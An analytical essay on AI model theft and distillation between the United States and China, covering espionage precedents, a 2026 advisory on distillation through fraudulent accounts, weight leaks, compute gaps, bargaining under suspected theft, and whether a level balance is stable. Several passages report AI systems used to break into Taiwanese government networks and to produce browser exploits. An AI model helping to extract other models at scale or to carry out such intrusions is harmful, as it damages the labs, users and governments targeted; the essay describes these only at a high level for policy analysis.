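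The reply, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), emphasized how slowly stealth had spread. A Soviet physicist published the underlying science in 1962, but thirty years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service, no other country had fielded a bomber like the B-2. Being second may also bring little advantage if a small defect is enough to make an aircraft detectable. Mauro Gilli told Gady that China evidently doesn't consider missiles sufficient, since it also builds aircraft carriers, fighters and attack submarines. *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the journal that had published the original article. Horowitz had earlier warned that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable".

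Farley is right that Gilli and Gilli's argument covers only the most complex systems, and even for those it is less convincing now. In December 2024, two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft flew in public view, before any comparable American fighter had entered service. The flights suggest that a rich and patient state can eventually overcome the obstacles Gilli and Gilli describe. They hardly show that theft is a shortcut, because China had invested heavily for decades in the industry that produced the aircraft.

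### What East Germany gained from its spies

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured the returns to theft more directly in the case of East Germany, by studying the information that its informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. Their data come from SIRA, a database of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. According to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, the database contains 189,725 pieces of information, each with its arrival date and its source's code name.

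The study compares the flow of stolen information in each industrial sector with the gap in total factor productivity, the difference in how much East and West Germany produced from the same labor and capital. The gap narrowed more in sectors where spies had delivered more information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. As a hypothetical example, if East German industry was half as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 43 percent as productive without the espionage. According to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), the study also found that an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

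These estimates are uncertain. The Stasi did not pick its targets at random, and if it spied most for the sectors where the government was also investing most, part of the gain may have come from the investment. Output figures from planned economies are also unreliable.

Stolen technology can also displace research at home, and productivity measured during the years of copying may not reflect the later harm. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360 rather than on its own designs, and East Germany joined the program. The decision let the bloc use a large stock of proven software but committed it to following IBM.

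The East German results are compatible with the argument that imitation is not cheap. Glitz and Meyersson found that a few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains, and that the gains were particularly large in sectors close to West German technology. Gilli and Gilli would expect these sectors to benefit most, because they had the most absorptive capacity. East Germany as a whole was too far behind for espionage to let it catch up. Chinese AI labs, which trail the frontier by months, are more like the sectors that gained most from espionage.

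### The distillation advisory of September 2026

Most of the public accusations of AI theft concern distillation. Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) traces how they escalated. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in June it accused Alibaba of using some 25,000 such accounts. Between these accusations, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

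On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that named those four firms along with StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

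The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a claim about awareness, not direction. The distinction also matters for the theory because Brooks and Wohlforth reserve "balancing" for policies that aim to restrain American power, and a company that copies a competitor to save money has no such aim. Beijing still gets some of the benefit of balancing if it lets the company continue.

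CISA describes the benefit as acquiring capabilities "in less time with fewer costs", according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies also disputed the best-known evidence that catching up is cheap, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training. They wrote that this figure leaves out the cost of data the company obtained through distillation. According to DeepSeek's own technical report, the figure covers only the final training run and none of the earlier research, so it was never the full price of catching up.

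Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that none of the six firms immediately responded to requests for comment. In response to an earlier accusation, DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on ordinary web data and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That statement leaves open whether DeepSeek used data generated by Claude or Gemini.

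The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI companies* that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a common practice and said that American companies extensively distill Chinese models. It also accused Washington of defending a monopoly on computing power and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The ministry had made much the same case in an earlier reply about Moonshot, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Distillation could be common without these firms having distilled American models, but the ministry's claim that it is common makes its denial less reassuring.

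American companies disagree about distillation. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse a legitimate technique with the unauthorized taking of data. Nvidia profits when more companies train models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which championed the investigation, compete with the firms it accused. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The charge that the firms broke the American companies' terms of use is therefore stronger than the charge of theft. The advisory's detail makes it likely that large-scale distillation took place, but the agencies belong to one side's government, and if the labs supplied the data, the agencies' account is not independent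 of the labs' complaints.

### Stolen know-how and leaked weights

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, while secretly working with technology companies in China. Such files have much the same limits as a fighter's blueprints, because Google designs its chips but has other companies manufacture them, and manufacturing is the hardest part for China.

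Know-how about training AI models may spread more easily than know-how about developing fighter jets. Much of it is tacit, such as knowing which experiments failed or how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. But a few hundred people can build a leading model, far fewer than it takes to develop a fighter. They also publish some of their methods and change employers, so one experienced researcher can bring a new lab a useful share of the old lab's know-how, often without breaking any law.

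Neither Ding's conviction nor the September advisory concerns the theft of a frontier model's weights. The best-known leaks of weights involved less advanced models. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. A lab whose frontier weights were stolen might not notice, or might not disclose it, so the public record is a poor guide to whether such a theft has happened.

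### How much each channel can save

| Channel | What the copier gets | What it still has to supply | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A sample of a model's answers | A model to train, chips and good researchers | East German industry |
| Theft of know-how | Designs and methods | Chips or factories, and most of the tacit knowledge | The F-22 files |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | Chips to run it and people to put it to use | None close |

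Gilli and Gilli's theory fits the theft of weights worst, because a stolen model, unlike a blueprint, already works. The file incorporates what its developers learned by trial and error, so the thief doesn't need to understand it. In the formula, *s* is close to 1 for that model, and the thief also skips the training run, which would otherwise be a large part of *B*. Complexity becomes an obstacle again when an army wants to use the model. Gilli and Gilli expected states to need many disciplines and much trial and error to build AI into their weapons, and stealing weights does not remove that work. A theft could therefore erase a lead in capability but leave much of the leader's military advantage, except in hacking.

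Distillation is closer to what Glitz and Meyersson measured. The copied material is small in volume. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of another model's answers would have been less than 0.1 percent of the total. But most of East Germany's gains came from a few good pieces of information, and developers can use a model's answers late in training, when a small amount of good data has a large effect.

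Some observers think that Chinese labs owe most of their progress to their own talent. China's foreign ministry, which has an interest in saying so, credits "high-level technological self-reliance" (Associated Press, 2026). Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution offered better evidence in 2025: more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. Anthropic's own figures also support this view. It attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax, yet CAISI rated a DeepSeek model the most capable Chinese model it had tested by the spring of 2026.

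Labs outside China can also collect the answers of American models. OpenAI told Congress that it had seen occasional traces of such activity from Russia, according to Caixin, but no Russian lab has come close to the frontier. Talent and computing power must therefore explain much of why China, rather than another country, is only months behind.

This doesn't tell us how far behind China would be without distillation. If copying helps most where a lab is already strong, as the East German results suggest, then copying and the lab's own ability reinforce each other, and their effects can't be cleanly separated. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models. That would be true of a lab that did nothing else, but DeepSeek has also published its own methods for training and running models more cheaply. A lab that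 can do such work might take the lead if American labs slowed down.

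## What theft does to the size and visibility of a lead

If China copied the weights of the best American model, most of the gap between the two countries' models would disappear at once. The gap could then reopen at a rate that depends on how well Chinese developers build on the stolen model and how many chips they have. The theft could also leave the two governments with different beliefs about the gap, but Wohlforth's case for peace depends on a gap that both can see.

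### One theft, followed over time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is 18 months ahead, the middle of the range that Anthropic wants to lock in. Its rival steals weights that are 2 months old, so the gap falls to 2 months. From then on the rival advances at half the leader's speed, so the gap grows by half a month every month. It reaches 8 months after a year and takes 32 months to return to 18.

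In general, a thief that copies a model *a* months old and then advances at a fraction *v* of the leader's speed will, after *t* months, trail by

a + (1 − v)t

| What the thief can do with the stolen model | v | Gap after a year | Time until the gap is 18 months again |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run it but not improve it | 0 | 14 months | 16 months |
| Improve it at half the leader's speed | 0.5 | 8 months | 32 months |
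| Improve it at three quarters of the leader's speed | 0.75 | 5 months | 64 months |
| Improve it as fast as the leader | 1 | 2 months | Never |

Even when the lead returns to 18 months, it is still shorter than it would have been without the theft. At half speed, it would have grown to 34 months in the same time.

If the rival steals a new model every year, the gap moves between 2 and 8 months, however large the original lead was. Even a 24-month lead would fall to 2 months after the next theft. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 happen to span roughly the same range, so a leader that suffered a theft every year would be no further ahead than the United States is now.

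Assuming that the follower moves at half the leader's speed may be too favorable to the leader. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and a constant lag means both sides are moving equally fast. The Decoder notes that an independent index shows the gap staying roughly constant, although CAISI thinks it is widening. But Chinese labs kept up partly through distillation and restricted American chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave them up to nine months behind. Following is also easier than leading, so a lab that had just cut the gap to two months would have less left to copy and might slow down.

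### The chips a thief would still lack

A country with few chips could run enough copies of a stolen model to look for flaws in a rival's networks, but not enough to use AI across an economy. The shortage also lowers *v*, because developers find better methods largely by running experiments. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to turn into a lasting lead in algorithms, especially once AI models do much of the research.

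In its 2028 proposal, Anthropic wrote that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures match the high scenario in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. In his median scenario, which assumes half as many Huawei chips, the share falls to 1 percent by 2027.

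Huawei's production has turned out closer to McGuire's high scenario. He assumed 800,000 chips for 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. For 2026, Epoch expects 1.5 million, halfway between his two scenarios. Those chips would have the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is still just under 4 percent of Nvidia's own expected output, equal to 23 million H100s.

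Comparing the two companies exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because China has other chip designers and also buys, smuggles and rents foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

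| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. Smuggling may be larger than the table suggests, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put it at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

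Rental is even harder to estimate. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese provider. Rented chips would be less useful to a thief, who would risk discovery by running stolen American weights in someone else's data center. Washington could also try to cut off the rentals in a crisis.

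### Why the compute gap can outlast the model gap

A thief can copy weights in hours, but China has to build factories before it can make more chips. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

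American compute is growing quickly too. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity the world adds doubles every nine months. If total American and Chinese compute both grew at that rate from their present shares of 72 and 10 percent, China would need about 26 months to reach today's American total. By this rough measure, the compute gap is about two years, several times the model gap, and stealing a model does not shorten it.

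American export policy could shorten the lead a lot. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A, a chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below four. In the most permissive scenario, China would gain slightly more than the United States. Washington declined to allow the B30A but later approved the H200. IFP (2026) thinks the H200 rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, about four times what China could make in a year. By Epoch's higher estimate of Huawei's output, a million chips would be closer to one year's production.

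Bernstein Research is more optimistic about China's own chip industry. It forecasts that production will exceed Chinese demand by 2028, Forkast reports. Even if that is right, China could remain far behind, because demand depends on what its companies can afford. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI.

### When only the thief knows

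A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, since the victim could retaliate and close the route the thieves had used. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese hacking group that worked for clients including the Ministry of State Security and the army. The group operated from May 2018 to June 2026, and the US Justice Department seized its platforms only that August. American agencies may have known about the group long before then, so the case is weak evidence about detection, but it shows that such an operation can last eight years.

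Watching how a rival uses AI might not expose a theft either. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Taiwanese government networks over four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security firm that investigated could not tell which model the attackers had used.

If a theft goes undetected, the leader overestimates its lead. It could then insist on more than the thief would concede, as in the bargaining example where the two sides disagree about *p*. The thief could correct the leader's error only by admitting the theft.

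A thief that secretly held the leader's models might be calmer, because it would have less to fear from the lead and less reason to sabotage it. But a crisis would be dangerous if the leader relied on an advantage it no longer had.

### When the leader only suspects a theft

A leader that suspects a theft but cannot confirm it doesn't know whether it is 18 months ahead or only 2. Planning for the average of 10 months would make little sense, because the leader can be fairly sure that its actual lead is not 10 months.

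The bargaining example shows how much risk such a leader might take. Suppose the leader makes one final demand, and war would destroy value worth 0.1 to each side. A rival that had stolen nothing would let the leader have up to 0.9 of the benefits, while a rival with the stolen model would fight over anything above 0.65. Demanding 0.65 is therefore safe, but the leader expects to get more on average by demanding 0.9 if it thinks the probability of theft is below 56 percent. A leader that put that probability at 50 percent would demand 0.9 and accept a 50 percent chance of war.

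If war cost each side 0.4, a more realistic figure for nuclear powers, the leader would take the risk only if it put the probability of theft below about 6 percent. Nuclear weapons would therefore make a leader that suspected theft much more careful, but they would not help a leader that did not suspect it at all.

An innocent rival would find it hard to clear itself, because a guilty one would deny the theft too. It might even prefer to remain under suspicion, since the leader in the example demands less when it strongly suspects theft.

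### Models that the labs keep to themselves

Public comparisons of American and Chinese models, including Raschka's, depend on what the labs release. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 and believes Chinese labs are also starting to keep their best models proprietary.

If both sides delay releasing their models, the true gap equals the public gap plus the leader's delay minus the trailing side's delay. Suppose the public gap is 3 months, American labs hold their models back for 4 months and Chinese labs for 3. The true gap is 4 months. But each government can at best know its own side's delay. If each assumed the other was hiding nothing, Washington would believe it was 7 months ahead and Beijing would believe it had caught up. More fearful governments would make the opposite mistake and greatly overestimate the other side's secret models.

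Holding models back also makes theft more valuable. A thief that stole two-month-old weights from a lab that delays release by four months would have the model two months before the lab's customers. If the thief gave the model to its hackers and kept releasing weaker ones, public tests would still show the old gap.

Compute is easier to judge from outside, because chip sales appear in customs records and company accounts, and outsiders can estimate the size of data centers. Epoch estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A leader that wants its rival to recognize the gap could therefore make a stronger case with its chips than with its test scores. Chip rental could undercut this advantage, because renting 9 million H100-equivalents would give China access to about half of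 the world's AI compute.

### How the leader's responses look to its rival

A leader worried about theft could try to develop AI faster. If it worked 50% faster in the example, annual thefts would leave a gap of up to 10 months instead of 8. Each month would also contain more progress, so the largest difference in capability between thefts would nearly double. But power would then shift further with every theft, and the rival would see the leader pulling away faster, which in Powell's model gives it more reason to act early. Faster development would also leave the labs less time for testing.

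Keeping a model secret makes it harder to distill because a rival cannot query it. Secrecy does less to stop a spy inside the lab, and it leaves the rival to guess what the lab has. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. A lab can withhold a model and still publish its capabilities, which would make the gap easier to see. This would probably not make China less afraid, but its fear would at least be based on real capabilities.

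Tighter security does the most to preserve the lead. If thefts happened every two years instead of every year, the gap would grow to 14 months before each theft. But the rival would lose its cheapest way to catch up, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state in that position to turn to more violent methods. Announcing better security long before it is ready would be a particularly poor choice because it would give the rival a deadline for stealing whatever it could.

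Security that detects theft, unlike security that prevents it, takes nothing away from the rival, but it makes the size of the lead easier to know. A lab with reliable records of who had copied its weights could tell its government whether the lead was still intact. The government would then be less likely to bluff with an advantage it had lost or to accuse an innocent country.

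## Whether a leveled US–China balance would be stable

If theft and distillation kept erasing the American lead, American and Chinese models would be roughly equal in capability. Balance-of-power realists would expect that to be safer than American dominance. Waltz made their best-known argument for two equal powers in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964) and developed it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). But he was describing two superpowers that depended very little on each other, whereas a China that caught up by copying American models would depend on those models.

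### Why Waltz preferred two powers

Waltz expects each of two superpowers to watch the other closely, because each knows which state could destroy it and cannot rely on anyone else to deal with the threat. During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain spoke of a quarrel between people of whom the British knew nothing. Waltz pointed out in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that Truman could not say the same of the Koreans in 1950.

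Two superpowers also rely on their own strength instead of their allies'. In 1914 Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse and Russia could not let France fall, so the most reckless member of an alliance could drag the others into war. In 1956 the United States could force Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt, because American security did not depend on either of them. The United States and the Soviet Union also did little business with each other, which gave them less to quarrel about.

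With only two powers, a loss for one looks like a gain for the other, so each reacts quickly to small changes. Communist guerrillas in Greece prompted the Truman Doctrine, and plans for a West German state prompted the Berlin blockade. Waltz admits that two powers will often overreact, but he thinks several powers are more likely to miscalculate, as Hitler did when he hoped that his opponents would not unite. He considers miscalculation worse because it leads to great wars. He writes that overreaction leads at most to some unnecessary weapons and perhaps some limited wars, but the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people.

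Finally, Waltz expects two powers to learn from their crises. When their interests conflict, he worries more if there are no crises, since a crisis shows that somebody is resisting. The United States and the Soviet Union were both inexperienced and known for impulsiveness, but he thinks they became cautious whenever it mattered.

### Deutsch and Singer's case for several powers

Deutsch and Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, published the same year Waltz first made this argument. They begin by counting the relationships between powers. A system of *n* powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. More pairs give a state more chances to find that its opponent on one issue is its partner on another.

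Each state must also divide its attention among more rivals as the number of powers grows. With n powers, it can give each of the others an average of 1/(n − 1) of its attention. Suppose that two states drift into armed conflict only if they devote at least 30 percent of their attention to each other. Two superpowers always exceed that threshold, but with five powers the average share falls to 25 percent, which is below it. Arms races should also be slower with more powers, because a state with four possible enemies does not aim every new weapon at the same one.

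Deutsch and Singer use "stability" to mean both peace and durability. They define a system as stable only if it avoids large wars, most of its states survive and none becomes dominant, so even peaceful American dominance would count as instability. They concede that a multipolar system eventually destroys itself, but they consider a tight bipolar system much less stable in both the short and the long run.

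Waltz fears divided attention most, because it lets an aggressor go unnoticed or leads each state to expect that another will deal with it. He added in 2000 that uncertainty about relative strength grows with the number of powers, partly because nobody knows how well a coalition will hold together. The averages in Deutsch and Singer's argument also depend on states spreading their attention evenly, but by 1914 the European powers had formed two blocs that watched each other about as closely as two superpowers would.

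### The part that nuclear weapons played

The Cold War cannot settle whether a balance between two powers is stable, because both sides also had nuclear weapons. The ancient rivalries between Athens and Sparta and between Rome and Carthage, each pair the leading powers of their time, ended in ruinous wars. Waltz himself found it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone had kept the peace during the Cold War. He thought some of its crises would have led to war in earlier times, and he called nuclear weapons the other great force for peace.

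His explanation matters for AI because he distinguishes between relative and absolute weapons. Tanks are relative, since their value depends on how many the other side has, so states have to keep comparing arsenals. Nuclear weapons are absolute because once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add nothing to its safety, and it no longer has to compare.

AI models are much more like tanks than nuclear weapons. A model that finds flaws in software is valuable mainly if it finds them before the other side does, and no level of capability is obviously enough. Two countries that were level in AI would therefore have no natural point to stop competing. If nuclear deterrence was the main reason the Cold War stayed stable, it should still provide stability whether China is level in AI or a year behind, as long as both countries can retaliate. If AI began to threaten both arsenals,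 being level would add little stability, because each side might fear that waiting would let the other strike first.

### Waltz's premises in a balance reached by theft

The United States and China would still watch each other closely if their AI capabilities were level. Officials in each country already regard the other as the main competitor, and Washington would pay even more attention to a China that had caught up. But this attention would be less useful than it was in the Cold War, because there is little to see. Satellites could count Soviet missile silos by the 1960s, but they cannot show whether a country has stolen an AI model.

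China would stay level with the United States in AI only while its labs could keep copying American models or their own research kept pace, whereas the Soviet Union could go on making atomic bombs after 1949 without more American secrets. A balance that depends on copying gives the United States a reason to cut off access, and gives China a reason to act before that happens. The two economies are also much more closely tied than the American and Soviet economies were. According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the impact of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". These ties make a war more damaging for both countries, but they also cause disputes over chips and minerals that the Cold War superpowers did not have.

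Each side would be able to react quickly only to the parts of the balance it can see. A rival would have time to respond to new data centers, which take months to build, but could not respond to a theft it had not detected. Overreaction could also do more harm than Waltz assumed. A superpower that overreacted to a missile program bought missiles it did not need, but a government that overreacts to a rival's model might sabotage a harmless project or tell its own labs to skip safety tests.

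The United States and China could learn from crises to some extent, as the Cold War powers did. They have some experience of managing incidents, and in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI. But Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, and they then had decades to get used to weapons that changed fairly slowly. AI is changing faster, so what officials learned from one crisis might be out of date by the next.

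Waltz also assumed that both superpowers were so much stronger than everyone else that no third state could upset the balance. China joined the Soviet side in 1950 and had broken with it by the early 1960s, and neither change upset it. The United States and China together have about four fifths of the world's AI compute, so the assumption fits them as a pair. It fits less well when they are compared with each other, because the American share is about seven times the Chinese one, and stealing models would not change that.

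### Kahl's asymmetric bipolarity

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, expects an uneven balance of this kind even without a major theft. In his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he disputes the Trump administration's view that the race has one finish line and one winner. He divides the competition into four areas: advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over which technologies other countries use, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A country can lead in one without leading in the others, so he thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

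In this forecast, American companies keep their lead in the most advanced AI services. Chinese companies gain ground by selling slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and by putting AI into machines and infrastructure. Kahl thought the administration's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip made this outcome more likely, because the chips would help China in areas where good models are enough. Beijing limited that effect by holding up the purchases, at least until May 2026.

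An asymmetric balance can be peaceful, as it was in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States but a larger army in Europe. But asymmetry makes it easy for the two sides to disagree about who is stronger. American officials might judge strength mainly by models and chips, and Chinese officials by drones and factories. In the bargaining model, such disagreement can lead both sides to expect too much from a war.

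Kahl's categories also show that theft might not level the balance. Copying American models would remove one of America's main advantages, while China would keep its strengths in manufacturing. China could then take the lead if compute matters less than Kahl and Anthropic believe. Otherwise, the United States would still be ahead, though by less than before.

### Open weights and third parties

A thief would probably keep stolen weights secret, but several Chinese labs accused of distilling American models publish the weights of their own models. Anyone can then download whatever capabilities those labs gained by copying. If dozens of countries and thousands of private groups can run nearly the same models as the US and China, the balance might not stay bipolar.

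Open models have become much stronger since 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared open and closed models on four benchmarks, scoring each model relative to the best result of its period. Meta's Llama-2 averaged 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

Open models still trail closed ones. In the ranking of September 1, 2026 that Mozilla cites, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The average lag was four months in early 2026, slightly longer than the three months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate how well open models perform. Countries that distrust Chinese software have weaker alternatives.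 On December 3, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open models may be catching up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Epoch's estimates do not show the lag shrinking, so convergence is better treated as a possibility than a forecast.

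To become a great power, a country that downloaded a model would also need the compute to run millions of copies, and an economy and armed forces that could use them. In Switzerland, a small, rich country, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. That makes Switzerland less dependent on foreign companies, but the system would remain bipolar in Waltz's sense.

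Open weights would make the biggest difference in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had fixed in the public code but not yet in the version people were using. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. A year earlier, Epoch had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A criminal group might therefore be able to run something close to the previous year's best model at home, where no company could switch it off.

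The spread of AI to private groups weakens Waltz's first premise, that each side knows where danger comes from. If a private group used an open model to shut down a Chinese port during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might well blame Washington. Retaliation also does little to deter a group without territory. The spread would also not bring the benefits that Deutsch and Singer expected from more powers, because criminal groups would add threats without giving either government new partners.

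The two governments have a shared interest in keeping dangerous models away from such groups. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest in 1968, when they backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite their rivalry. But models are harder to control than nuclear weapons, because building a bomb takes rare materials and anyone can copy a file. There are also good reasons to allow open models. Mozilla mentions East African farmers who use one offline on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava. In 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Any American restriction would have done little about the Chinese models already online.

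### Whether a close race makes AI less safe

Anthropic's 2028 paper gives another reason to fear a level balance. If Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Jeffrey Ding doubts this in a footnote to his critique in ChinAI, where he writes that a large American lead would not necessarily be safer and quotes a model in which more competitors can reduce the danger.

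That model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

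A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability largely decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much safety the teams choose when each does the best it can given the others' choices. The result depends on what the teams know. The table shows the probability of disaster from their formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

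| Teams | What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 5 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | No team's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Only its own | 56% | 19% | 3% |
| 2 | Every team's | 42% | 23% | 10% |
| 5 | No team's capability | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | Only its own | 72% | 44% | 1% |
| 5 | Every team's | 67% | 45% | 22% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know its own chances has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is weak or that a rival is right behind it. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other numbers.

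Going from two teams to five usually increases the danger. Ding quotes the exception, in which each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. The risk then falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. At this level of enmity, adding teams reduces the risk only when *μ* is above about 3.8, where the race is already fairly safe, with a risk of about 5 percent or less.

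### How far the model supports Ding

The passage Ding quotes is about the number of teams, whereas Anthropic's claim is about the size of the lead. The model has a direct result on the lead for the case in which everyone's capability is known. Suppose the best team is ahead of the second by *L* and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − L, so winning is worth at most s − L to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as

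s ≤ L/e

The leader can therefore choose more safety when its lead is larger, and complete safety once *L* is as large as *e*. This result disappears if the teams know only their own capabilities, because the leader then cannot respond to the size of its lead. Washington and Beijing are in between, because they can test each other's released models but not the secret ones. Ding claims only that a large lead is not *necessarily* safer, which is consistent with the model, but on the whole the model favors Anthropic's side.

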